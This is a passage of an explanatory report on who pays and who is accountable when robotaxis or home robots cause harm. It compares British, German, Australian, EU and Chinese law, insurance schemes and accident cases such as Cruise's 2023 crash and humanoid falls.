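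Permit sanctions affect the people who can change the software. After California closed its freeways to Waymo in November, the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which no fine had led it to do. The extreme case is Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned the next month. NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, which was small compared with the loss of the business. General Motors stopped funding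 the robotaxis at the end of 2024, though it also blamed their cost and the competition.

California suspended Cruise's permits partly because of what the company told the regulator or left out. A regulator that learns about violations from companies needs a severe penalty for concealment, and the suspension shows that California is prepared to use one.

Suspending a robotaxi fleet is too severe a penalty for ordinary traffic offences. A driver who rolls through a stop sign pays a modest fine each time an officer notices. No regulator would close a city's robotaxi service over one stop sign, so the company may pay nothing until somebody decides that its violations form a pattern. Suspension also hurts passengers who did nothing wrong, and it may cause injuries if the cars are safer than the human drivers who replace them. The more a city depends on a company, the harder it becomes to suspend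 it, whereas a court can take a licence from one bad driver without disrupting other people's travel.

California's graded restrictions are the closest equivalent to a driver's fine, because the department can make them small. It could keep a fleet away from schools at pick-up time. The Austin school district asked Waymo to do roughly this, and the company refused. The department could also create a fairer version of the points system. Companies must report each car's mileage every quarter, so it could count notices per million miles and begin restrictions above a set rate. The rate would depend on how many officers were watching and how willing they were to do the paperwork, but a company could at least know in advance what restrictions a run of small violations would bring.

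## Laws that name a responsible company and make the insurer pay first

Closing freeways to a robotaxi fleet may prevent another crash, but it doesn't compensate a pedestrian who has already been hurt. In Florida or California, she has to sue and prove that somebody was careless or that the machine was defective. Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* tries to spare her most of this by making the car's insurer pay her first and then try to recover the money from the maker. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes a company responsible for how the car drives, but most of that Act is not yet in force.

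### The insurer's duty to pay

Section 2 of the 2018 Act applies when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place in Great Britain. If the vehicle is insured, its insurer is liable for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property, regardless of whether anyone was careless or the car was defective. Property claims are capped at the same amount as in compulsory motor insurance generally, but injury claims have no cap. According to the legal scholar James Goudkamp, these rules took effect on 21 April 2021 and do not extend to Northern Ireland.

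The person in the driving seat can claim too. A driver who steers into a wall by mistake cannot make a liability claim against himself, but if the car steers into the wall while driving itself, its insurer has to compensate him. According to the official notes to the 2018 Act, someone who hands over control effectively becomes a passenger. He loses this protection if the accident was wholly due to his carelessness in letting the car drive itself when that was not appropriate, for example in weather the manual ruled out.

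Insurers can exclude only software changes that the policy prohibits and failure to install safety-critical updates. These exclusions apply only to people whom the policy insures. If an owner ignores an urgent update and the car then hits a cyclist, the insurer must pay the cyclist and may try to recover the money from the owner. The Act also bars limits on the insurer's liability "in any other way", so a passenger's claim should survive any waiver he accepted when he installed a taxi app.

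These rules apply only if the car meets two conditions. It must be on the transport secretary's list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and it must have been "driving itself" at the time of the accident, meaning that no individual was controlling it or needed to monitor it. A car using Ford's BlueCruise fails the second condition because its driver has to watch the road.

### One claim, from the crash to the maker

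Suppose a car that meets both conditions hits a pedestrian, whose injuries and lost earnings come to £80,000. She had stepped out against the signal, and a court would put 25 per cent of the fault on her. Her claim would then go as follows:

1. She claims £80,000 from the car's insurer.
2. The insurer shows that she was partly at fault, which reduces the claim by £20,000.
3. A judgment, an arbitration award or a binding agreement fixes the insurer's liability at £60,000, and the insurer pays.
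4. The insurer claims up to £60,000 from the maker, or from anyone else who would have been liable to her.

When a victim is partly at fault, English law normally reduces their compensation by comparing their fault with someone else's. A car cannot be at fault, so for the reduction in the second step, the 2018 Act requires courts to treat the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault.

| Claim | Who has to prove it | What they have to prove |
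|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian against insurer | The pedestrian | The car was on the list, insured and driving itself, it at least partly caused the accident, and she lost £80,000 |
| Reduction for her own fault | The insurer | She contributed to the accident or to her injuries |
| Insurer against maker | The insurer | The car was defective or the maker was careless, and this caused the injury |
| Maker's defence to a defect claim | The maker | For example, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time |

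If the insurer proves a defect, the maker ends up paying £60,000 and the pedestrian bears £20,000. If the insurer cannot prove one, it bears the £60,000 itself. The pedestrian keeps her money either way. If she had accepted £50,000 to settle quickly and the insurer later recovered £60,000 from the maker, the insurer would owe her the extra £10,000.

It is still hard to prove that a learned driving system is defective, but the difficulty now falls on the insurer, which has more resources than a victim. An insurer has its own experts and may see dozens of crashes involving the same software, where a victim sees one. But the expert evidence could cost more than the £60,000 at stake. Insurers will probably save up similar claims or agree a formula with the makers in advance, and neither approach requires anyone to find out why the car failed to detect this particular pedestrian. If one company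 both develops the software and insures the fleet, it may have nobody to pursue, and the cost will be passed on in the premium.

The pedestrian still has to prove that the car caused the accident and that it was driving itself, and both could be hard to prove. The Act doesn't define "caused", and an insurer might argue that a car didn't cause an accident if it braked perfectly when someone ran out from behind a van. The evidence that the car was driving itself is in the car or on the maker's servers, and Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, a law firm's briefing, points out that the Act has no provisions on recording and sharing vehicle data. The motor policy normally covers a careless human driver as well, so she can claim from the same insurer before she knows whether a person or the car was driving. But if a person was driving, she has to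 prove negligence.

### A company that answers for the driving

The 2024 Act covers the part of accountability that an insurer cannot take on. The transport secretary must authorise a car before it can drive itself under the Act, and the car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching it, ready to intervene. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company (or, in theory, a person) with general responsibility for making sure the car keeps meeting that standard. The entity must be of good repute, competent and financially sound, and be named on a public register.

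If nobody on board is in charge, the journey also needs a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems on the way. In a service like London's, Wayve might become the authorised company and Uber the licensed operator, though neither has that role today. The authorised company would be responsible if the car failed to detect a pedestrian, and the operator would be responsible if the car broke down in a tunnel and nobody answered the passenger's call.

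Both the authorised company and the operator could often be responsible, as with the Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin on a remote assistant's advice. Under the British Act, the company escapes a penalty for a traffic offence only if the operator's breach of its own rules "wholly caused" the offence. The assistant's wrong advice would probably not clear the company, whose design let the car act on it.

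The Act also covers traffic offences by cars that have no driver to ticket. A car commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Nobody has to prove that hypothetical driver's state of mind. The transport secretary can then fine the authorised company, order it to change how its cars drive, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulations will set the maximum fine and may tie it to turnover, which would matter far more to a large company than a $300 ticket from a school bus camera. The secretary can also order the company to compensate road users for "inconvenience or annoyance". Emergency crews count as road users, so an ambulance service held up by robotaxis could in principle receive compensation.

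The Act calls the person in the seat the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. This immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The car has to give a prompt the person can perceive, allow enough time to respond, keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if there is no response. If it fails to cope safely, the person stays immune for what results. Someone who takes over when the car has just created a dangerous situation also keeps the immunity if they drive as well as a careful and competent driver would. This is more lenient than the rule Elish describes in aviation, where a pilot who mishandles a sudden handover takes the blame.

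The immunity has limits. The person still has to be fit and qualified to drive, and remains responsible for unpaid tolls and for where they leave the car. In court, the person must also prove that the car was driving itself, which again requires the car's records.

### What is in force in December 2026

Most of the scheme in the 2024 Act has not yet taken effect. The official text, updated to 12 June 2026, marks the rules on authorised companies, licensed operators and the person in the seat as not yet in force. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), published by the law firm Anthony Gold in late October, gives late 2027 as the planned date for the full set of regulations.

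| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act) | In force since 2021, for cars on the list |
| Permits for automated passenger services (2024 Act) | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Fines and compliance orders for breaking permit conditions | Not in force |
| Authorised company, licensed operator and penalties for traffic infractions | Not in force |
| Immunity for the person in the seat | Not in force |
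| Independent accident inspectors | Not in force |
| Limits on calling a car "self-driving" in advertisements | Start on 7 January 2027 |

The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft on 17 June and consulted on it until 9 September, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Simmons & Simmons. The Act requires the principles to aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This gives regulators a benchmark that the philosophers found missing for learning software, though someone still has to decide how to measure it.

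Permits already give local authorities a say that Austin's council never had. A taxi-like service without a conventional licence needs a permit from the national authority, and in London, Transport for London (TfL) must also consent. If TfL doesn't reply within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The government must also consult any emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially. Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London* reports that some London Assembly members worry about splitting the decision between TfL and the national agency that manages the permits. Their concern is reasonable, because each body could blame the other for a bad decision. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) has a chapter on who decides whether to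 allow these services.

### The gap created by the safety driver

The supervised cars that Uber and Wayve run in London may fall outside the 2018 Act, because a car that needs someone to monitor it is not "driving itself". The law firm Anthony Gold thinks the safety driver's role could exclude the insurer's strict liability in most cases, though it says this depends on the driver's duties, not just the driver's presence. A private hire licence doesn't put a car on the transport secretary's list either.

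Suppose one of these cars hits the pedestrian with the £80,000 claim. She can sue the safety driver for negligence, but she has to show that he had a reasonable opportunity to prevent the crash and missed it. That is easy if he was looking at his phone, but it may be impossible if the software turned into her at the last moment, because a car at 20 miles an hour covers about 13 metres in the second and a half that a driver may need to react. If he was careful, she can only claim against the carmaker or Wayve for a defect or for carelessness, which is the expensive case that the 2018 Act was supposed to pass on to the insurer.

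| | Car with no one who needs to monitor it | Supervised robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver careless, software also at fault | No such driver | £60,000, if she proves the driver's carelessness |
| Nobody careless, software defective | £60,000 from the insurer | £60,000, if she can afford to prove the defect |
| Nobody careless, no defect she can prove | £60,000 from the insurer | Nothing |

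If the driverless car is on the list and its driving caused the accident, as the table assumes, she has a stronger right to payment when nobody is at the wheel than when a trained professional is.

The present arrangement leaves her no worse off than if an ordinary minicab had hit her. The safety driver is legally responsible for the journey, and a court can question him. Most crashes he could have prevented by braking will probably lead to a payment. But the software can make errors that no minicab driver would, and if the driver is the easiest person to sue, her lawyer has good reason to concentrate on his lapses. He could easily become a moral crumple zone, as Vasquez did in Tempe. The 2024 Act's immunity would not protect him even if it were in force, since it covers only people in authorised cars that do not need monitoring.

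The problem extends beyond Uber and Wayve. Safety drivers in the government's pilot scheme will also need a taxi or private hire licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. Claims from supervised pilots could therefore raise the same question.

The 2024 Act may eventually close part of the gap. When its amendments to the 2018 Act take effect, a car will count as "driving itself" when it travels with an authorised self-driving feature engaged, and the definition will no longer mention monitoring. On that wording, an authorised robotaxi would remain covered even if its operator kept an attendant at the wheel as a precaution. Test cars without an authorisation, which most need monitoring, would still not be covered.

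### Germany and Australia

German law avoids the safety-driver problem because payment does not depend on who or what was driving. Under the Road Traffic Act, the vehicle's keeper, usually the person or company that runs it and pays for it, is strictly liable for injury or damage arising from its operation, unless the cause was force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The rule is more than a century old and covers a human-driven taxi, a supervised robotaxi and an empty one alike. The London pedestrian would therefore recover three-quarters of her loss in Germany without having to show that the car was driving itself. She would also avoid much of the argument over whether the car "caused" the accident, although a court can reduce her claim, sometimes to nothing, if she was at fault.

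The German system has limits too. It caps strict liability for deaths and injuries at a total of five million euros per accident, which the legislature doubled to ten million for automated and autonomous driving. A victim who needs more has to prove fault or a defect.

In 2021 Germany added rules for cars that drive in approved areas with no one on board. Each car needs a technical supervisor, an individual who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes when stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor's liability, and the maker must declare to the authorities that the car meets the legal requirements.

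Britain's licensed robotaxi operator will normally be a company, whereas Germany's supervisor is always a person. An identified person is easier to question after a crash, but also easier to blame for a decision made in a few seconds from a camera picture. The keeper's strict liability reduces this risk in compensation claims, because the victim does not have to show that the supervisor did anything wrong.

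Germany also acted earlier than Britain on evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills contrasts Britain's 2018 Act with the German requirement for a "black box" that records whether the driver or the system was in control. The car's keeper must also arrange for that data to go to others who need it to pursue or contest a claim over an accident involving the car. Neither British Act gives victims an equivalent right. The 2024 Act lets regulators require companies to share information, and it mentions public authorities, manufacturers and insurers as possible recipients, but not injured people. Anthony Gold nevertheless expects claimants to get such material early.

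Australia does not yet have a national automated vehicle law. In 2024 the federal government consulted on one that would create an "automated driving system entity", a corporation similar to Britain's authorised company, which would certify the system and owe a continuing duty to keep it safe. Payment is more complicated because each state and territory runs its own injury insurance for road accidents, and some of these schemes pay regardless of fault. Transport ministers agreed in 2019 that the schemes should cover crashes by automated cars. States whose schemes still depend on fault have to specify who is at fault in a driverless crash, much as Britain did when it attributed the car's behaviour to the insurer.

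### Explanation, blame and trust

Under the 2018 Act, an injured pedestrian receives money but no explanation of the crash. Once the insurer has paid, she has little reason to ask for the car's records, and she would learn nothing from a confidential deal between the insurer and the maker. Under the 2024 Act, specialist inspectors will be able to investigate crashes, demand evidence, search premises with a warrant and interview a witness before the police do. They are not allowed to decide who is to blame, although a report may contain facts from which readers can work it out. This resembles the approach to air accidents that the Oxford Robotics Institute credits for the public's trust in flying. It is unclear whether the pedestrian will be able to read the report, because the Act leaves publication to later regulations.

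The Act deals with blame separately from compensation. It punishes companies that give regulators false safety information or withhold required information, with up to five years in prison for individuals, but it creates no offence of running software that makes a bad turn. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone, the maximum rises to 14 years. A company may have to nominate an individual to be responsible for its information. If the company commits the basic offence, that person does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

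If regulations required the company to report results like the late detections that the tester saw and ignored, and it did not, the nominated individual would have to explain what they had done to prevent the omission. If nobody had noticed the weakness, nobody would be guilty, and rightly so. The culpability gap would remain, but the public could be more confident that nobody was hiding anything. The nominated individual could become a crumple zone, a compliance officer who takes the blame for data that engineers control. Having taken reasonable precautions is a defence, but the officer has to prove it.

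There is no evidence that these laws have raised trust. Britain has had the insurer-pays-first rule since 2021, yet Britons were the most uncomfortable with driverless cars in YouGov's eight-country survey. Germany has an even broader rule, but Germans were about as uncomfortable as Americans, who have to sue. The comparison is crude because countries differ in many other ways, and few people know their own country's liability rules. Still, it does not suggest that a good compensation law reassures the public by itself.

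Companies expect trust to come from experience. Kaity Fischer of Wayve told CNN that supervised rides would "prove safety" and "build trust" (Ziady, 2026, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*). The industry association techUK likewise argues that early services are the way to win public confidence. Both have an interest in early launches, and neither offers evidence. An injured person's claim is least certain during the supervised stage, so a badly handled crash in London could reduce public trust instead.

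The advertising rules may affect trust more directly, by reducing misplaced trust. From 7 January 2027, companies may describe a car to British consumers as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" only if the government has listed or authorised it. Simmons & Simmons gives eight protected terms, which do not include "Autopilot". The 2024 Act also contains a broader offence of confusing people about what a car can do, which might cover such names, but it was not in force when the official text was updated in June. If the rules work, some drivers should trust their cars less because they will know they have to watch the road.

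Researchers could survey people before and after the authorised-company rules begin to see whether the rules affect trust, but driverless taxis may reach London at about the same time. Unless the researchers tell only some respondents about the law, they will not be able to separate the effect of having a responsible company from the effect of seeing the cars.

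## Domestic robots and who pays for harm in the home

Britain's rule that insurers pay first covers listed vehicles on roads and in other public places, so it does not help people hurt by a robot in a private home. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, 38 American states have liability insurance rules for autonomous vehicles, with minimum cover ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Owners of humanoid robots generally need neither insurance nor a licence.

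A road crash also leaves more evidence than an accident at home. The police may write a report, other drivers may have seen the crash, and the number plate leads to an owner and an insurer. In an opinion article for HK01, a Hong Kong legislator points out that officials can quickly look up a vehicle's model and safety record after an accident, but have no way to check a service robot's software version, past faults or updates. In a home, the only witnesses are usually the family. The best recording may come from the robot's cameras, and the maker may have it when the victim does not.

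The owner of a domestic robot also gives it orders. If an owner tells a humanoid to carry hot soup past a toddler, it may be fair to blame the owner for any harm, but the order also lets the maker blame the owner when its own software fails.

A person injured by a domestic robot is often related to whoever gave it the order. If a robot hurts a child, the parent who would have to sue the maker may be the one who switched the robot on. Some parents will not sue because they blame themselves, and others because they do not want a court to examine how they run their home. Few people outside the family may hear of the accident, so an accountability gap at home could leave many injured people uncompensated without lowering public trust much.

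### What domestic robots have damaged so far

Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for more than twenty years, and their best-known accidents are minor. In 2015 one sucked in the hair of a South Korean woman asleep on her floor, and rescue workers had to free her. The following year an American described online how his Roomba had driven through his puppy's mess at night and spread it around the house. Its maker, iRobot, told reporters that this happened a lot. It later promised to replace a newer model for free if it failed to avoid solid pet waste in its first year. Such a promise gives buyers some information about the product, but this one covered only the robot, not damage to the home.

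Robotic mowers are more dangerous because they have blades. In 2021 the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and her colleagues tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs. Every model had to touch a hedgehog before it reacted, and some then cut the animal badly. The study was about wildlife, and hedgehogs are smaller than children, but the result is a good reason to keep crawling children off the lawn while a robotic mower is running.

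Nobody has useful accident figures for humanoids in homes, because so few homes have one, but one warning came from a laboratory. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American robot maker Figure AI, sued the company for dismissing him. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. At about the same time, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, the company was placing its third-generation robot in homes for early testing. The public learned of the alleged refrigerator incident through the employment dispute, not an accident report.

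Most documented injuries from humanoids happened at public shows. Scenari Economici's *Robotica, intelligenza artificiale e danni collaterali* describes a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid weighing almost 32 kilograms, that kicked a child in the stomach during a demonstration in Xinjiang, without seriously hurting the child. A few months earlier, another G1 lost its balance at a show and broke a man's nose. The site relied partly on a social media clip, so the details are uncertain, but similar accidents could easily happen in a living room.

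### Who controls a robot that someone else is steering

According to Mondaq, NEO, 1X's home humanoid, is roughly 60 to 70 per cent autonomous. A person in California wearing a virtual-reality headset does the rest and can see into the buyer's home. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts minutes, chores or movements. For example, a robot could fold towels by itself all morning and need help only with the stairs, where a mistake would do the most harm.

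During a remote session, several parties share control. The owner chooses the chore and the time, and 1X said at the launch that its staff could connect only with the owner's approval. The remote worker moves the arms and decides where the robot goes, while the robot's software normally keeps it balanced. If the robot falls during the session, the cause may be the worker, the software or the connection, as with the dropped pan. Approving the session does not make the owner responsible for any of these, just as letting in a plumber does not make a householder responsible for the plumber's soldering.

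In most legal systems an employer has to pay for harm that its staff carelessly cause at work. If the robot company employs the remote worker, an injured visitor can therefore claim from the company without proving that the robot was defective. She still has to show that a person was steering the robot and did so carelessly. If a contractor in another country employs the worker, the visitor first has to identify the contractor.

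Chinese law may already have a close parallel to humanoid subscriptions that include remote help. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper Legal Daily that a rental firm that sends an operator along with its robot supplies "equipment, operation and technical service". Under article 1191 of China's Civil Code, the firm pays for the operator's mistakes, and it can recover the money from the operator only in cases of intent or gross negligence. These subscriptions also combine a robot with an operator, although the operator sits thousands of miles away.

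Remote workers can also do harm without moving the robot. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers in Venezuela, whose job was to label images from test versions of the Roomba, had shared some of them on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said that the people in the test homes had agreed to be recorded, but that agreement hardly covered sharing the images on social media.

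Privacy and accountability conflict in the home. The video that would show who was steering when a robot fell also shows the family's private life, so many owners will want the company to delete it quickly. A visitor who makes a claim two months later may then find that the video is gone. A log of who was in control at each moment, without any images, would protect the family's privacy better and still show who was steering when the robot fell.

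### A visitor's claim in Britain

Suppose a 30-kilogram humanoid robot, walking across a hallway in Leeds under its own control, falls over and breaks a visitor's wrist. Her losses, including lost earnings, come to £12,000. She might recover the money in three ways.

The owner is the obvious person for an injured guest to claim against. English law requires whoever occupies a house to take reasonable care that visitors are reasonably safe there. The guest has a good claim if the owner kept the robot running after it had stumbled twice that week, or ignored a warning in the manual to keep guests away while it walks. If the robot had crossed the same hallway for months without trouble, the owner probably did nothing wrong, and the claim would fail.

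Household insurance does not solve that problem. Many policies cover an owner's legal liability to visitors, but the insurer pays only what the owner owes, which is nothing if the owner was careful. The wording may cause more trouble, since most household policies predate machines that walk around on their own. Garlick, in *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*, describes brokers struggling to work out which policy applies when an autonomous system goes wrong. The insurers of the household, the maker and a remote-assistance contractor could each argue that another should pay.

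On 29 October 2026 the insurer Tokio Marine HCC International and the British broker Adrian Flux announced what they called the United Kingdom's first policy for humanoids in the home. According to Blu Radio, a Colombian broadcaster, the policy covers:

- accidental damage to the robot, and its theft
- sudden damage that the robot does to the home or its contents, up to £5,000
- injuries to visitors and damage to other people's property
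- recovering the robot or switching it off safely after a sudden failure

Adrian Flux prices each policy individually. The companies expect humanoids to reach more British homes from 2027, so the policy is available before most of its likely customers have one.

The £5,000 limit applies to the owner's home and belongings. It is ample for a television but would cover little of the damage from a serious kitchen flood. The limit does not apply to the visitor's wrist, because the policy covers injuries under the owner's personal liability, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The policy therefore has the same weakness as ordinary household insurance: it removes any doubt about whether the owner has cover for a robot, but it does not make a careful owner liable. iXBT's claim that the policy sets a legal precedent on who pays overstates what a private contract can do, since the visitor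 isn't a party to it and no court has to follow it.

The insurance cover for switching off a robot is especially useful for two-legged robots. A robot vacuum stops when its power fails, but a two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance and may collapse. Its owner cannot safely approach a flailing 30-kilogram machine to pull out the battery, so there is a good case for paying someone with the right equipment to do it.

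The visitor's last option is to claim against the maker under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, but she has to prove that a defect in the robot broke her wrist. As with a learned driving system, the cost of expert evidence could easily exceed her £12,000. If an update introduced the fault, the maker may also argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the robot, which is a defence under the Act.

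| Route | What the visitor has to show | Who pays | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's negligence | The owner should have foreseen the fall | The owner or the owner's insurer | The robot had given no sign of trouble |
| Remote worker's negligence | A worker was steering, and did so carelessly | The worker's employer | The robot was walking by itself |
| Maker's product liability | A defect caused the fall | The maker or its insurer | She cannot afford to prove the defect |

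If the robot toppled without warning while walking by itself, as it did in Leeds, only the third route remains. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has proposed making this route easier. Its consultation, which opened on 8 October, proposes treating software and AI systems as products under the 1987 Act, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government will then decide whether to legislate.

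### The same fall in the European Union

The visitor would have a stronger claim against the maker in Hamburg if the robot was new enough. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states had to bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from the original "after 9 December", which would have left a robot sold on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

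The directive counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the instructions, any recall and any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each of these easier to prove. The Hamburg claim could go as follows:

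1. The visitor presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a medical report, photographs of a level floor and a statement from the owner.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the balance logs, and limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets.
3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
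4. If the maker does comply, she can still argue that the robot obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use, which also creates a presumption of defect.
5. If the evidence is too technical for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty, the court must presume a defect or the causal link, provided she shows that it is likely.
6. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs that show someone pushing the robot.

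A robot that falls over on a level floor in front of witnesses is close to the simplest case of an obvious malfunction, so an injured visitor might win a claim without an expert who can interpret a neural network. A robot that grips a hand slightly too hard would be a more difficult case, because people may disagree about whether it malfunctioned.

The new rules on updates matter most for robots that change after the sale. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker that can send updates has that control. Under this rule, the maker might have to pay in Matthias's example of a robot dog that learns to gallop and injures a child. The directive could therefore close the gap in compensation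 while leaving open whether anybody was to blame.

The maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For an updatable robot, that time includes the whole period in which the maker controlled it, which makes the defence harder to use. Member states may restrict this defence further.

If the maker is outside the Union, the visitor can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative, and if there is neither, from the company that stored and shipped the robot. This matters for cheap imports such as the Unitree R1, an entry-level Chinese humanoid that costs $4,900 according to Mondaq. Companies cannot use a contract to limit their liability to victims under the directive, so a clause in the robot's app would not defeat the claim.

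The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a maker may have deleted its recordings under its ordinary privacy policy long before anyone sued. The visitor could then rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, but she would have to show, without the best evidence, that a defect was likely.

### Which states have acted

*Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a survey by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland published on 3 November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. The count appears to date from early October, since the survey puts the deadline two months away. It therefore leaves out Germany, whose government published its act on 27 October, to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

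| Country | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Hungary and Croatia | Finished |
| Germany | Finished, in force from 9 December |
| Cyprus, Lithuania, Poland and others | Started |
| Ireland | No draft law published by 4 December |
| France and Spain | No significant progress reported |
| Northern Ireland, which must also comply | No significant progress reported by September |

Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that the responsible Irish government department still expected to meet the deadline, then five days away. If a state misses the deadline, the visitor cannot rely directly on the directive against a robot company, because directives bind states and not private parties. She would have to claim under the old national law and ask the court to interpret it in line with the directive where its wording allows.

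Even if countries pass their laws on time, the laws will differ a little. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulty of proof, so victims there will qualify for the presumption more easily. The German act goes further on evidence by letting courts order third parties, including suppliers, software companies and market surveillance authorities, to disclose documents. A contractor that employs remote workers could then have to produce its session records even if the visitor never sued it. If a third party refuses, the court can penalize it but does not presume a defect, since that would punish the maker for someone else's refusal.

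The old law is also expected to operate alongside the new rules for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A family that bought a robot in November 2026 and a neighbour who bought the same model that Christmas could have different rights after identical accidents. An injured visitor's rights could also depend on when the robot was sold, which few visitors will ask about.

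### Safety rules before the accident

Safety rules also affect compensation for such injuries. Under the new directive, a court presumes the robot was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

The main new safety law is the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers software that performs safety functions. If a safety component learns its behaviour from data, an independent body must assess it before the maker may sell it. Machines whose safety software makes decisions must also record data about those decisions and keep it for a year. Such a record could explain many falls, but the regulation reserves it for authorities checking compliance and gives injured people no right to see it, though a German court might now order its disclosure.

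The regulation may not cover home humanoids at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum is such an appliance, while a robotic mower is generally machinery. A humanoid that loads the dishwasher could be classed as either. If it counts as an appliance, the rules on safety components that learn would not apply to it, although it is far stronger than a vacuum cleaner.

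The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, requires makers to notify the authorities without undue delay when they learn that a consumer product has caused a death or serious injury. This is the closest equivalent to a police report for accidents at home, but it works only if the family tells the maker.

The best-known technical standard is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014 for personal care robots, including mobile robots that do household tasks. It is voluntary, though a maker can use compliance as evidence of careful design. It predates the current two-legged home robots. Standards for machines commonly treat stopping as the safe response to a fault, but a humanoid that stops correcting its balance may fall on someone nearby. The organisation has been revising ISO 13482 to cover service robots generally,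 and it is drafting a separate standard for industrial robots that have to keep their balance.

Other countries have fewer specific rules. According to Mondaq, the United States has no coherent framework for humanoids in the home. In Britain, a report presented in Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* recommends that the government introduce tailored rules for robots that help care for people at home. Elderly and disabled users need such rules more than most, since they may be unable to avoid a falling robot or gather evidence afterwards.

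### China's rental robots

China has the best evidence on what happens after accidents involving humanoid robots, because it has by far the most humanoids in public use. According to Garlick, a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 deliveries in the first half of 2026. Legal Daily reports that 153,000 Chinese companies were involved in renting out robots by 2 April, 38,200 of which had registered in 2025. Many of these companies probably do not own a humanoid, but shops and schools are evidently able to rent one.

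In March 2026, four humanoid robots performed on a stage in a shopping centre in Linyi, in Shandong province. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly warned people to stay back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. During a martial arts routine, one robot hit a boy with its leg and injured him. Liu Xiaocheng, who works in the local rental trade, told a newspaper that the robot could not interrupt its routine in time. The rental company paid all the boy's medical costs and an allowance for his nutrition.

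The boy's family received the money quickly and without a lawsuit, even though he had crossed the cordon. Liu explained that firms in the business assume people control the robots, so the operator is probably responsible. Liu added that the firms usually accept full responsibility to avoid disputes and keep their customers. This worked because the bill was small and the company had a reputation to protect, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen after a permanent injury.

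Deciding who pays is harder when the harm has several causes. In December 2025 a humanoid robot at a restaurant opening in Hangzhou lost its balance on a red carpet and smashed a drinks machine. The organiser blamed careless operation, while the rental firm said it had asked for a level floor. Their contract did not cover such an accident, so they settled privately and each bore part of the loss. Xu Ying, a Beijing lawyer, told the newspaper that courts would divide such losses by fault and cause, or equally if they could not determine each party's share. An equal split would at least give the restaurant some compensation when nobody can establish why the robot fell.

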